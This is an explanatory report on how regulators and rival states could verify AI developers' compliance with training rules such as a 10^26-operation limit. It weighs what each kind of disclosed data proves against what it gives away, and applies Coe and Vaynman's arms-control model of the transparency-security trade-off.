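# How much information AI developers should have to disclose when their training is verified

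## Why developers know more than verifiers, and why they hold information back

Verifying AI training means checking whether a company or state has followed a rule about how it builds AI models. Such a rule might cap the computing power used to train one model, ban certain kinds of training data, or require a developer to notify its government before starting a large project. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, another state or a joint inspectorate. The inspected party, which technical papers call the prover, is the developer, data-centre operator or state whose training the verifier checks. The inspected party makes a compliance claim, a narrow statement such as "this run used less than 10^26 operations", and the verifier tries to confirm it.

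To confirm even a narrow claim, verifiers usually have to look at material that reveals more than the claim. Rivals and foreign governments would often like to have this extra, or collateral, information, and it causes most of the difficulty in designing the checks.

### What a training run leaves behind

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer's software feeds the network a batch of examples (passages of text, for a language model), measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The new weights are w − ηg, where w is the old weights, g is the gradient (the calculated effect of each weight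 on the error) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A training run repeats this step many times. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes monitoring training through the chips that carry it out, describes large runs as thousands or millions of such updates, spread over weeks or months and over hundreds or thousands of specialised chips with fast connections between them. Engineers measure the total work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 such chips for a little over three months, in a large building with a large power supply.

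Besides this physical footprint, a training run leaves files. These include the training data, the code that processed it, and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses in advance, such as the learning rate or the share of training that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The software logs errors, progress and chip use. It also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. The run ends with the final weights, which are the model itself. The stored data, code, hyperparameters and checkpoints make up the training record. Anyone with this record and enough chips can repeat a stretch of the run and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Shavit's scheme relies on such comparisons. Developers would have to keep a training record for each model, and the verifier would test whether retraining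 from it produces the weights that the chips had logged.

### What the verifier cannot see

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the hardware without the developer's help. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for basing checks on computing hardware because advanced training needs so much of it (roughly double every six months for the past decade), inspectors can count and measure it, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Governments also have satellite imagery and intelligence services. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such methods show only the broad shape of another state's investment in chips and power, and can't reliably provide detailed knowledge of what the chips compute.

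A verifier can learn little about a model's purpose from the hardware used to train it. Shavit notes that a model trained for social benefit and one trained for crime need the same machines and differ at most in code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. Most of the evidence that would distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one is in the training record, which the developer holds.

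Verifiers also cannot learn everything the developer knows by examining the finished model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for understanding models' inner workings inadequate for reliably proving anything about a model to another party, and adds that developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. The developer's advantage is therefore mainly that it knows how it trained the model: which data it used, how long it trained, and what it changed partway through. It may not fully know what the resulting model can do. Outside evaluators know much less. Harack observed in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that developers generally gave them "black box" access, meaning they could put questions to a model and read the answers but could not inspect its training data, algorithms or weights.

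Many of the rules under discussion are prohibitions, which makes the verifier's job harder. To show that a forbidden run did not take place, an inspected party has to account for what its chips did instead. A verifier could perfectly check every run the party declared and still miss an undeclared one on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit concedes that his own scheme could miss training runs small enough to fit on untracked chips. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the security features the scheme needs, and governments might be unable to find many of them.

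The value of a developer's own reports depends largely on what kind of cheater the verifier expects. Shavit assumes a covert adversary, a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party's reports have some value if somebody might check them, but otherwise it could falsify them without risk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification, though it says a system could start with self-reporting while engineers develop better tools.

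### What the developer cannot see

Developers lack information too, because they cannot observe what inspectors conclude from a file, whether they keep a copy or whom they tell. An inspector who reads chip logs to confirm that a training run stayed under a limit also learns how efficiently the developer used its hardware, which may interest a competitor much more than the run's total compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could inadvertently reveal other strategically sensitive information.

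Harack attributes part of the problem to human inspectors, who notice more than they came to see and can recall it later. No procedure can prove that they have forgotten it. With a computer program, by contrast, both sides can read the code beforehand and confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the check requires. Proposals for automated inspection build on this difference, but they also raise the question of whether the machine running the program is trustworthy.

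Verifiers also keep secrets, some for good reason. Harack gives the example of a test for dangerous biological knowledge, which may have to contain such knowledge to work. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass the test while defeating its purpose. The developer may therefore have to submit its model to a test it cannot read, even if both sides have agreed on the software that runs the test.

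All this gives a developer that has broken no rule a sound reason to resist inspection. According to Harack, companies fear that competitors will obtain the insights behind their commercial lead, and states fear that other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence of a violation, since honest and dishonest parties have overlapping motives for it. If a verifier asks for everything and a party refuses, the verifier cannot tell whether that party is hiding a violation or protecting a valuable method.

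### A government and its firms

In the domestic setting, a government checks companies under its own law. It can legally require them to keep records and hand them over, as governments already do with financial transactions, and Shavit notes that regulators can bring civil and criminal penalties against organisations that break the rules. A company that thinks a demand is excessive can contest it before a court or a legislature, but it cannot simply decline to take part. Its main way to avoid the requirements is to train in another jurisdiction, where the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions that developers can rent data-centre capacity.

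The company also has less to fear from the verifier itself, because a regulator does not build competing models. The company worries instead that another developer might obtain its methods through a leak, an official who later changes jobs, or a law that opens government files to the public. Safeguards on storage and staff can reduce those risks, so a domestic regulator can reasonably ask to see things that a foreign inspector could not.

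Legal powers help a regulator only if it knows where to direct them. The clearest example of what a regulator may not know about is a model that a company keeps for its own use. A developer may train a model, use it internally to write code or run experiments, and never offer it to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a released model generates evidence whether or not its developer cooperates, because users report on it, researchers analyse it, and journalists and competitors examine it. None of this evidence exists for an internal model. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

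Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular. A regulator can compel disclosure only after it has established that a system falls under the law, but to establish that, it needs facts it cannot yet compel, such as how much computing power was used in training. One federal bill they examined would let American officials request code, training data and weights. Even so, a company could run a highly capable internal system undetected for years, unless an employee disclosed it or the company released it. New York's law provides for a register of developers, but the register does not list their internal models.

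Their argument concerns market signals, but a large training run also produces physical ones. A regulator that tracked chips and electricity could notice that a company had trained a large model, even if the company never sold it, but would still not know what the model was. The regulator could also miss later changes, since companies can keep fine-tuning an internal model (training it further, often on their own data) with far less computing power than the original run.

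### Rival states

No one can force rival states to admit inspectors. A government that admits them usually does so because it wants to send inspectors of its own. Shavit cites as a precedent the START treaties on nuclear arms, under which Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A state under such an agreement may be both verifier and inspected party, as Harack and colleagues note, so it must be prepared to undergo every procedure it demands of the other side. No court will fine a state that cheats. The other party can protest, retaliate or abandon the agreement, but it needs evidence it trusts to do any of these.

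When rival states verify each other's training, each has reason to fear what the verifier will learn. A domestic regulator that reads a company's training code has to keep it confidential, but a rival state's inspectors might use the same code to catch up. Harack and colleagues plan for a harder case, in which a treaty also covers secret uses of AI by intelligence agencies and militaries. An outside inspectorate would ease the problem only if both states trusted it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites the difficulty of finding one as a reason to build the checks into hardware. That hardware would have to withstand attacks by national hacking services, a much harder requirement than a domestic regulator faces with most companies.

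The settings can overlap. An agreement between governments would in practice apply to private companies' data centres, putting the companies' trade secrets at risk along with the state's own secrets. A company might accept its home regulator seeing a training record but object strongly to a foreign delegation seeing it, and its government would probably support the company.

### The position in late 2026

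Events in the second half of 2026 have made these questions practical. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the matter. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen, Donald Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. The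 two leaders also reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As of late November, the two governments had announced no agreement that provides for inspections of training.

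One of the more ambitious proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training with FLOP thresholds. Because the parties do not trust each other, the coalition would verify the limits by tracking AI chips. However, Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, though they could after about five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

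Even the incident channel, which requires far less disclosure than an inspection would, raises concerns about sensitive information. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, observed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that its durability would depend on how the two governments protect such information. An agreement on training would need to protect much more. Unlimited access would settle most compliance claims, but few developers and no rival state would accept it. A signed declaration would expose almost nothing, but it would also prove almost nothing. Shavit therefore frames the design of a verification system as finding the least that a verifier can demand of an inspected party while still detecting violations with high probability.

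## Turning a rule on training into a list of data to collect

Shavit uses the term "minimal set of verifiable actions" for the least that a verifier can demand. "Verifiable" excludes signed assurances, and "minimal" excludes data collected only because it might be useful later. Because he asks for detection only with high probability, the verifier can examine a sample of records instead of all of them.

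The minimal set of data depends on the rule. Most government goals for AI are too broad to check directly, so someone first has to restate each goal as a property of a model, its data or its code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) sketches such restatements for agreements between states. A limit on military models could become a limit on weapons data in training. A duty to disclose training compute becomes a claim about a model's architecture and training data, from which anyone can calculate the compute. Shavit lists other properties that a verifier could check, such as the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, or the model's scores on standard tests. He also allows combinations, for example a ceiling on test scores that applies only to models trained by reinforcement learning on code for more than a certain number of operations.

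Suppose a rule bans training on text that contains code for cyberattacks, and a developer claims that the training text for a particular run contains none. To check this claim, the verifier needs the text, or a trustworthy search of it, and evidence that the developer trained the model on this text and no other. Establishing the second point usually takes more data than the first, because it involves code, settings and checkpoints that have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues likewise find that, across very different rules, most of the work lies in establishing which models, data and code the developer used, after which the verifier can run whatever test the rule requires.

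A restated rule can also fail to serve its original purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on computing operations may not prevent harmful capabilities, and Shavit concedes that researchers can't yet reliably predict a model's capabilities from its scale. If the restated rule is a poor substitute for the original, the developer still has to disclose all the data needed to enforce it, but the disclosure does little to improve safety.

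### Four claims behind one rule

Baker and colleagues try to account for all large-scale use of AI chips, by which they mean work that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. They adapt their method from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks both that a state's declarations are correct and that they are complete. For AI, they divide the task into four claims, which they call subgoals:

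1. The inspected party trained and ran its declared models in the way it declared.
2. Those models, with their data and code, have the properties that the rule requires.
3. The known data centres did no large-scale work that the party left undeclared.
4. The party has no hidden large clusters of AI chips.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. A party that intends to cheat will look for the claim that the verifier checks least well, so Baker and colleagues judge a system by its weakest part. This also limits what a verifier can reasonably ask for. If the verifier has almost no chance of finding a hidden cluster, demanding more detail about declared runs places a heavy burden on the developer and barely raises the chance of catching a violation.

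A party might also split forbidden work between a declared data centre and a hidden one, so that each part is too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this with a margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold in the rule.

Many rules can be checked without verifying all four claims. To check a cap on how many chips a state may own, a verifier needs declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, and can ignore what the chips compute. To check that a company serves its customers the model it advertises, the verifier only has to confirm that the declared work took place as described. To check a ban on some kind of training, the verifier needs to know how much of the chips' total work was not training, but it doesn't need the details of the non-training work.

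Reducing the number of declarations is worthwhile because some are much more sensitive than others. According to Baker and colleagues, declarations about chip use contain a laboratory's core property, its weights and algorithms, which a rival could exploit at once. Declarations about chip ownership are less directly useful to a rival. An adversary might use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

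### What each kind of data proves and gives away

The table lists the main kinds of data a verifier might collect. It applies to both domestic and international checks, although a leak to a rival state may do more damage than a leak to a rival company.

| Data | Rules it helps to check | What a competitor would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Caps on chip ownership; the upper limit on what a cluster could have trained | The developer's total capacity and how fast it is growing |
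| Power use | Bans on undeclared training; rough limits on total computation | When large runs start and stop, and how hard the site is working |
| Utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves) | Caps on training compute | How well the engineers use their hardware, and so what a run really costs |
| Network traffic | Bans on undeclared training; whether a declared run took place as described | How the developer divides a model among chips; if the contents are readable, the model and customers' data too |
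| Model size | Caps on training compute or on size itself | Roughly what the model costs to run, and how the developer balances size against data |
| Training data | Bans on certain material; caps on compute, through the amount of data | Sources, proportions and filtering methods, as well as any personal data |
| Code and hyperparameters | Limits on training methods; required safety steps | The algorithms behind the developer's lead |
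| Weights and checkpoints | Whether the declared run produced this model; whether it began from an older one | The model itself, ready to use |
| Evaluation results | Limits on capability; approval before release | The model's strengths, and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |

Someone other than the developer often already holds the data in the upper rows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip-hours, power draw, network layout and use of network capacity among the data that cloud companies record for commercial reasons. A domestic regulator could therefore get a first set of figures from the company that rents out the chips, without new equipment or access to a model.

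These figures are enough to answer some questions quite well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and found no published rate of false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, have since published one for the narrower problem of telling training apart from inference (the use of a finished model to answer requests). Their method looks for a repeating rhythm in the building's power draw, which arises because chips that train a model together work in step. In simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, as long as the operator did not try to hide them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used real chips and read nine counters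 built into Nvidia processors, including utilisation, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their software told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to weights, training data or hyperparameters.

Both results concern whether a chip is training at all. A rule about what the developer trains, or for how long in total, needs evidence from lower in the table. Physical readings taken from outside the chip can still reveal secrets. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture and hyperparameters from a chip's magnetic emissions or its memory traffic. Several rows that look harmless individually may also reveal a secret when combined.

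### Six sources of evidence

A verifier can often learn the same fact in more than one way, sometimes without any files. Baker and colleagues group the options into six "layers", each of which could in principle support all four of their claims. Three layers rely on equipment. Security features inside AI chips could sign certificates of the code and data each chip used. Network taps, separate devices on the cables, could copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Analogue sensors could measure physical quantities such as power, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work to check that the results match.

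Chips that certify their own work would give the fullest view, but individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken leading manufacturers' security features, and fixing the problem might mean replacing millions of chips. Engineers can add taps and sensors to existing machines, which avoids some of these problems. But taps and sensors depend more on the developer's records, because a reading looks suspicious only when compared with a declaration of what the chips were supposed to be doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to identify all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. It describes the output as raw evidence of compute use and leaves the question of whether the work was permitted to a later step.

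The other three sources rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services, which may also intercept communications or break into computers. None of these needs records from the developer. They are promising because large training projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Interviews also have a precedent in arms control, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have an explicit right to question a facility's personnel (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026).

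Methods that don't need records can still need cooperation. A government must let inspectors meet the staff, and a whistleblower programme works better if employees can see what their employer has declared and regularly meet the verifier in person. Of the three methods, Baker and colleagues expect only intelligence work to be effective against an unwilling party, and it applies to verification between countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* builds on this with a promise, taken from older arms treaties, that neither side will interfere with the other's satellites and signals collection. It also includes protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

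People are better at revealing that something happened than at measuring it. An engineer may well know that her company did a run it never declared, but few employees could give the number of operations in a run to within 20%. An interview can also reveal more than a log file does, because an engineer explaining why a run finished early may describe the method that made it faster. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow scope agreed by both sides. They also question how well these methods would work against a small, closely watched team, and expect them to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

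### An illustrative case: a limit of 10^26 operations

From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A law or treaty could turn this figure into a limit. Under such a limit, a hypothetical developer declares one 90-day run on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Compute accounting begins with a simple product. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives it in a proposal under which cloud companies would report each customer's compute to American export-control officials twice a year:

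operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of activity × number of chips

The H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. At that rate, 20,000 chips running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) would perform about 1.54 × 10^26 operations, which is over the limit. No cluster sustains its peak for months, so the developer may still have complied, but the verifier cannot confirm that from this calculation. With 12,000 chips, the maximum would be 9.2 × 10^25, and the verifier could have confirmed compliance in BF16 from the chip count and the dates.

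With 20,000 chips, the run complies if average utilisation was below 65%. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, and that developers commonly achieve about 50% in training. At 50%, this cluster would have performed 7.7 × 10^25 operations, well within the limit.

That estimate fails if the developer used FP8, a format that chips can process faster because it has only eight bits per number. The H100's peak in FP8 is twice its peak in BF16, so the ceiling rises to 3.08 × 10^26 operations and the permitted utilisation falls to about 32%. A run at 50% utilisation would then exceed the limit by more than half. The verifier therefore needs to know the number format as well as the utilisation. A rival would like to know the format too, since it shows whether the developer has learned to train reliably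 with less precise numbers.

A power meter does not solve this problem, because the energy needed for one operation varies with the format, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured this uncertainty on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' full capacity in the declared format. The figure fell to about 6% when the verifier could also repeat the declared work under observed conditions and the study's other restrictions applied. Most of the precision came from what the inspected party additionally disclosed or agreed to.

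The verifier could instead calculate the operations from the model. Suppose the developer trained a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every piece of text, with N = 400 billion parameters (another word for weights) on D = 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which software divides text. When the model processes one token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation again, a ratio that Rahman and Tajdari also use. This gives roughly six operations for each weight and token:

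6 × N × D = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

The run complies, with 28% of the limit to spare. The result also fits the hardware figures, as it implies an average utilisation of 47% in BF16. But to prove compliance this way, the developer has revealed the size of its model and the amount of its training data. A competitor would learn that it chose 75 tokens per parameter, a ratio that developers may run expensive experiments to get right.

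The rule has to define an operation more precisely than this, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. If the developer repeated the whole first pass in this way, its chips performed about 8 × N × D = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, although the model required only 6 × N × D = 7.2 × 10^25. Kimpson and colleagues count every operation the hardware executes, including the repeated ones. Both totals are legal here, but with a fifth more training data, only the 6 × N × D total would be.

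In each version, the developer would prefer to keep secret the facts that decide the case. It would mind disclosing the chip count and the dates much less, but they aren't enough to settle the question. The rule requires only that the total be below 10^26, so the verifier should ask for a bound rather than the exact value of any sensitive number. For the model, the claim is then that N × D is below 1.67 × 10^25. A model of 400 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens satisfies this, as does one of 1 trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, or 100 billion on 160 trillion. A competitor who learns only that the claim is true cannot tell which of these the developer trained.

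The developer still has to prove the bound, which requires a calculation using the real values of N and D. A domestic regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read those values and publish only the verdict. Between rival states, the values would have to stay in a place that releases only the verdict. Baker and colleagues describe a yes or no as the least revealing output, and warn that even a few kilobytes of results could leak an algorithm.

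The distance from the limit also affects how much the verifier needs to see. This developer's total could be 38% higher and still comply, so rough evidence is good enough. If the true total were 9.9 × 10^25, an error of just over 1% would change the verdict, and the verifier would have to examine the records far more closely. A developer that values secrecy can therefore reveal less by staying well below the limit.

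### Totals, or evidence on every workload

The example assumes a rule about a total. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks rules worth having will rarely take this form. He offers four that the United States and China might adopt. One would require models to reason in text that people can follow. Another would require developers to report their systems during and after training, and to commit to every checkpoint with a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes its content without revealing it. A third would permit only approved systems to operate, even inside the company that built them, and a fourth would forbid certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, to reveal little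 about compliance with any of these. He therefore wants evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass, a single trip of data through a model, so that a verifier could in principle check any rule.

Others would start from a short list of claims and collect the data needed to check them. Amodo gives three examples: that certain chips are doing only inference, that the model running on them is one that passed particular tests, and that training uses the agreed code and data. The parties would withhold weights, customer data, test questions and unrelated details of the infrastructure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work for a compute limit between states. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let the verifier check the entries, and then show that the chip-hours left unaccounted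 for were too few for a forbidden training run.

This method does quite well on the example. The cluster had 43.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier accepts the declared 7.2 × 10^25 operations and assumes that the developer could reach at most 60% utilisation in BF16, the declared run accounts for 33.7 million of those chip-hours. The other 9.5 million could have done about 2 × 10^25 more operations. Even if the developer secretly used them all on the same model, the total would be 9.2 × 10^25, which is still legal. The verifier learns nothing about the training data except how much it contributed to the operation count.

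The calculation depends on the number format, though. If the developer did the declared work in FP8 at the same 60%, it took less than half the available time, leaving enough for a second, undeclared run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The model could also exceed the limit even if every figure the developer gave for these 90 days was true. If the declared run began from an older model that had already used 5 × 10^25 operations, the model's complete training comes to 1.22 × 10^26. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence about the starting weights, which counts of chips and operations don't provide.

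Adding the number format, the origin of the starting weights, and enough of the training record to confirm both would close these gaps. Cankaya's system would collect far more evidence, because it covers every workload. If each update used 16 million tokens, the run consisted of about 1.9 million updates spread across 20,000 chips, and the system would capture evidence for all of them to check whether the run stayed within a compute limit. That is too much for this purpose, and Cankaya himself asks readers whether he is attempting too much.

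His argument is much stronger for a different rule, such as Shavit's example of a limit on the share of training that uses reinforcement learning. Two developers with identical clusters could each report 7.2 × 10^25 operations even if one had used reinforcement learning for 5% of its steps and the other for 60%. Totals also cannot confirm Amodo's third claim, that training follows agreed code and data. That claim reveals little, but a verifier would need detailed evidence from inside the run to confirm it. Baker and colleagues similarly consider software that only sorts chip activity into training and inference useful as a supplement, but too coarse to establish any of their four claims in full.

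The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Cankaya wants detailed evidence recorded but not shown to the verifier. The developer would keep the records and give the verifier only commitments to them, and the verifier could have a random sample examined later. Most of the remaining dispute is about what the equipment should capture, and his approach still has drawbacks there. Devices that read all the traffic in a data centre are a security risk even if they transmit nothing, and the developer has to store an archive worth stealing. He wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and preferably under 1%.

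Some narrow claims need almost no records. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, for instance so that 128 chips can communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer users' requests, since text needs little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange adjustments to the weights. An inspector would check the cables without needing to see the code. A state could restrict its inference chips this way and keep detailed records only for the clusters it uses for training.

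The short list is better for a domestic regulator with a single compute limit, particularly because the regulator can demand more data later if a figure looks wrong. Rival states can't correct a mistake as easily. If they agree on a limit now and add a rule on training methods two years later, they can check earlier runs only if someone recorded the evidence at the time. So they have a reason to record more than the first rule needs, as long as the developer keeps the records and each check reveals only the answer to an agreed question.

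## What each side gains and loses from disclosure

Rival states will open training records to each other only under an agreement that leaves both better off. Arms control negotiators have long faced the same problem and rarely solved it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a formal model to explain why. States spent about 2.2% of world output on their militaries in 2016, although an agreement to limit weapons could in principle produce the same balance of power more cheaply. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access.

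But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Revealing enough to prove compliance may also give the other side an advantage. Their model concerns two states and a weapon, so it applies most directly to agreements between rival governments.

### Who moves, and what monitoring changes

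In the model, two states divide something they both want, worth 1 in each period. State A is the verifier. State B is the inspected party, which might arm. Each period has four steps:

1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The costly action ends the game.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection ends the game in conflict.
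3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. The investment may fail, in which case B can try again later.
4. A receives a signal about what B did. The signal may miss an investment, but it never accuses B falsely.

If B's investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. A then has to offer B better terms, because B would now do better in a war.

While B stays closed, A relies on its own spies and satellites. When B opens up, A is more likely to detect an investment but also learns things that would help it in a conflict. Most earlier models left out this second effect.

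Without a deal, B stays closed and arms. In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman add that B then stays closed to keep A from exploiting what it would see, not to hide its weapons, since A already assumes that B is arming. This formalizes why a refusal is weak evidence of a violation.

### A deal without inspections

Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for such a deal when B stays closed. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

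δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the weight each side gives to the next period compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the detection probability, the chance that A notices an investment in a given period.
- S is the surplus, the total value that the deal saves for both sides by avoiding arming and conflict.
- k is the cost to B of one period of investment.
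- W is B's expected value once it has the weapon, and V is its value if the deal collapses before then.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. B forfeits its reward if the investment succeeds, which everyone sees, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain from arming, minus the cost.

With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.05, k = 0.02, S = 1 and W − V = 5, all the periods together are worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the deal saves 5% of the total to be divided. The right side of the condition is −0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.2175, and the left side is 0.95 × (0.05 + 0.95τ) = 0.0475 + 0.9025τ. The deal works if τ is at least 0.17/0.9025, or about 0.19.

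A has a 19% chance of catching B in each period, and B needs 20 periods on average to succeed. If B kept trying, it would succeed before A caught it only about 22% of the time.

The detection probability A needs varies considerably with the assumptions. It is 0.42 if B can arm twice as fast (λ = 0.10), 0.45 if arming is worth twice as much to B, and 0.07 if the deal saves twice as much. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. By the same reasoning, states could check a generous cap on training less closely than a complete ban.

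### A deal with inspections

If A's own intelligence cannot reach the required probability, B has to open up. Proposition 3 keeps the first condition, with the higher detection probability that openness brings and with V adjusted if A would now punish cheating by attacking. It also adds a second:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A could expect from a conflict started while B is open to inspection, and V is again what B gets without a deal. A will not accept less than X, and B will not accept less than it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal fails if these two demands add up to more than there is to divide.

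In the example, the total is 20 and the surplus is 1, so the two sides' values without a deal add up to 19. The second condition then holds only if X exceeds A's value without a deal by at most 0.77, which is less than 4% of the total. Beyond that point, A would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement, so B knows it can't rely on A's promise not to use it.

Suppose that A's own intelligence detects an investment with probability 0.10, and that each extra percentage point obtained through openness strengthens A in a conflict by 0.02 and weakens B by the same amount. A deal is then possible at any detection probability from about 0.20 to 0.49. The minimum rises slightly from 0.19 because A has more to gain from a conflict and so can offer B less. If each extra point instead strengthens A by 0.10, no level of openness satisfies both sides, because A's advantage reaches the limit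 at a detection probability of 0.177 and deterring B requires at least 0.188.

More inspection cannot solve this second case, but better-designed inspection might, if it reduced how much A learns for a given chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness gave A no advantage, the two sides could always reach a deal without perfect monitoring. They attribute the severity of the trade-off to the secrets kept near whatever the inspectors are checking. Fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) comes from a few large plants that may contain little else of military interest. But to confirm that nobody is turning it into warheads, inspectors might have to visit many military bases.

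### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it was protecting other secrets at the same sites. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

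Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Aircraft factories could switch between civilian and military production, and France would not accept limits on air or ground forces without inspections. Britain was complying with any likely limit but refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had, in the Admiralty's words, "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

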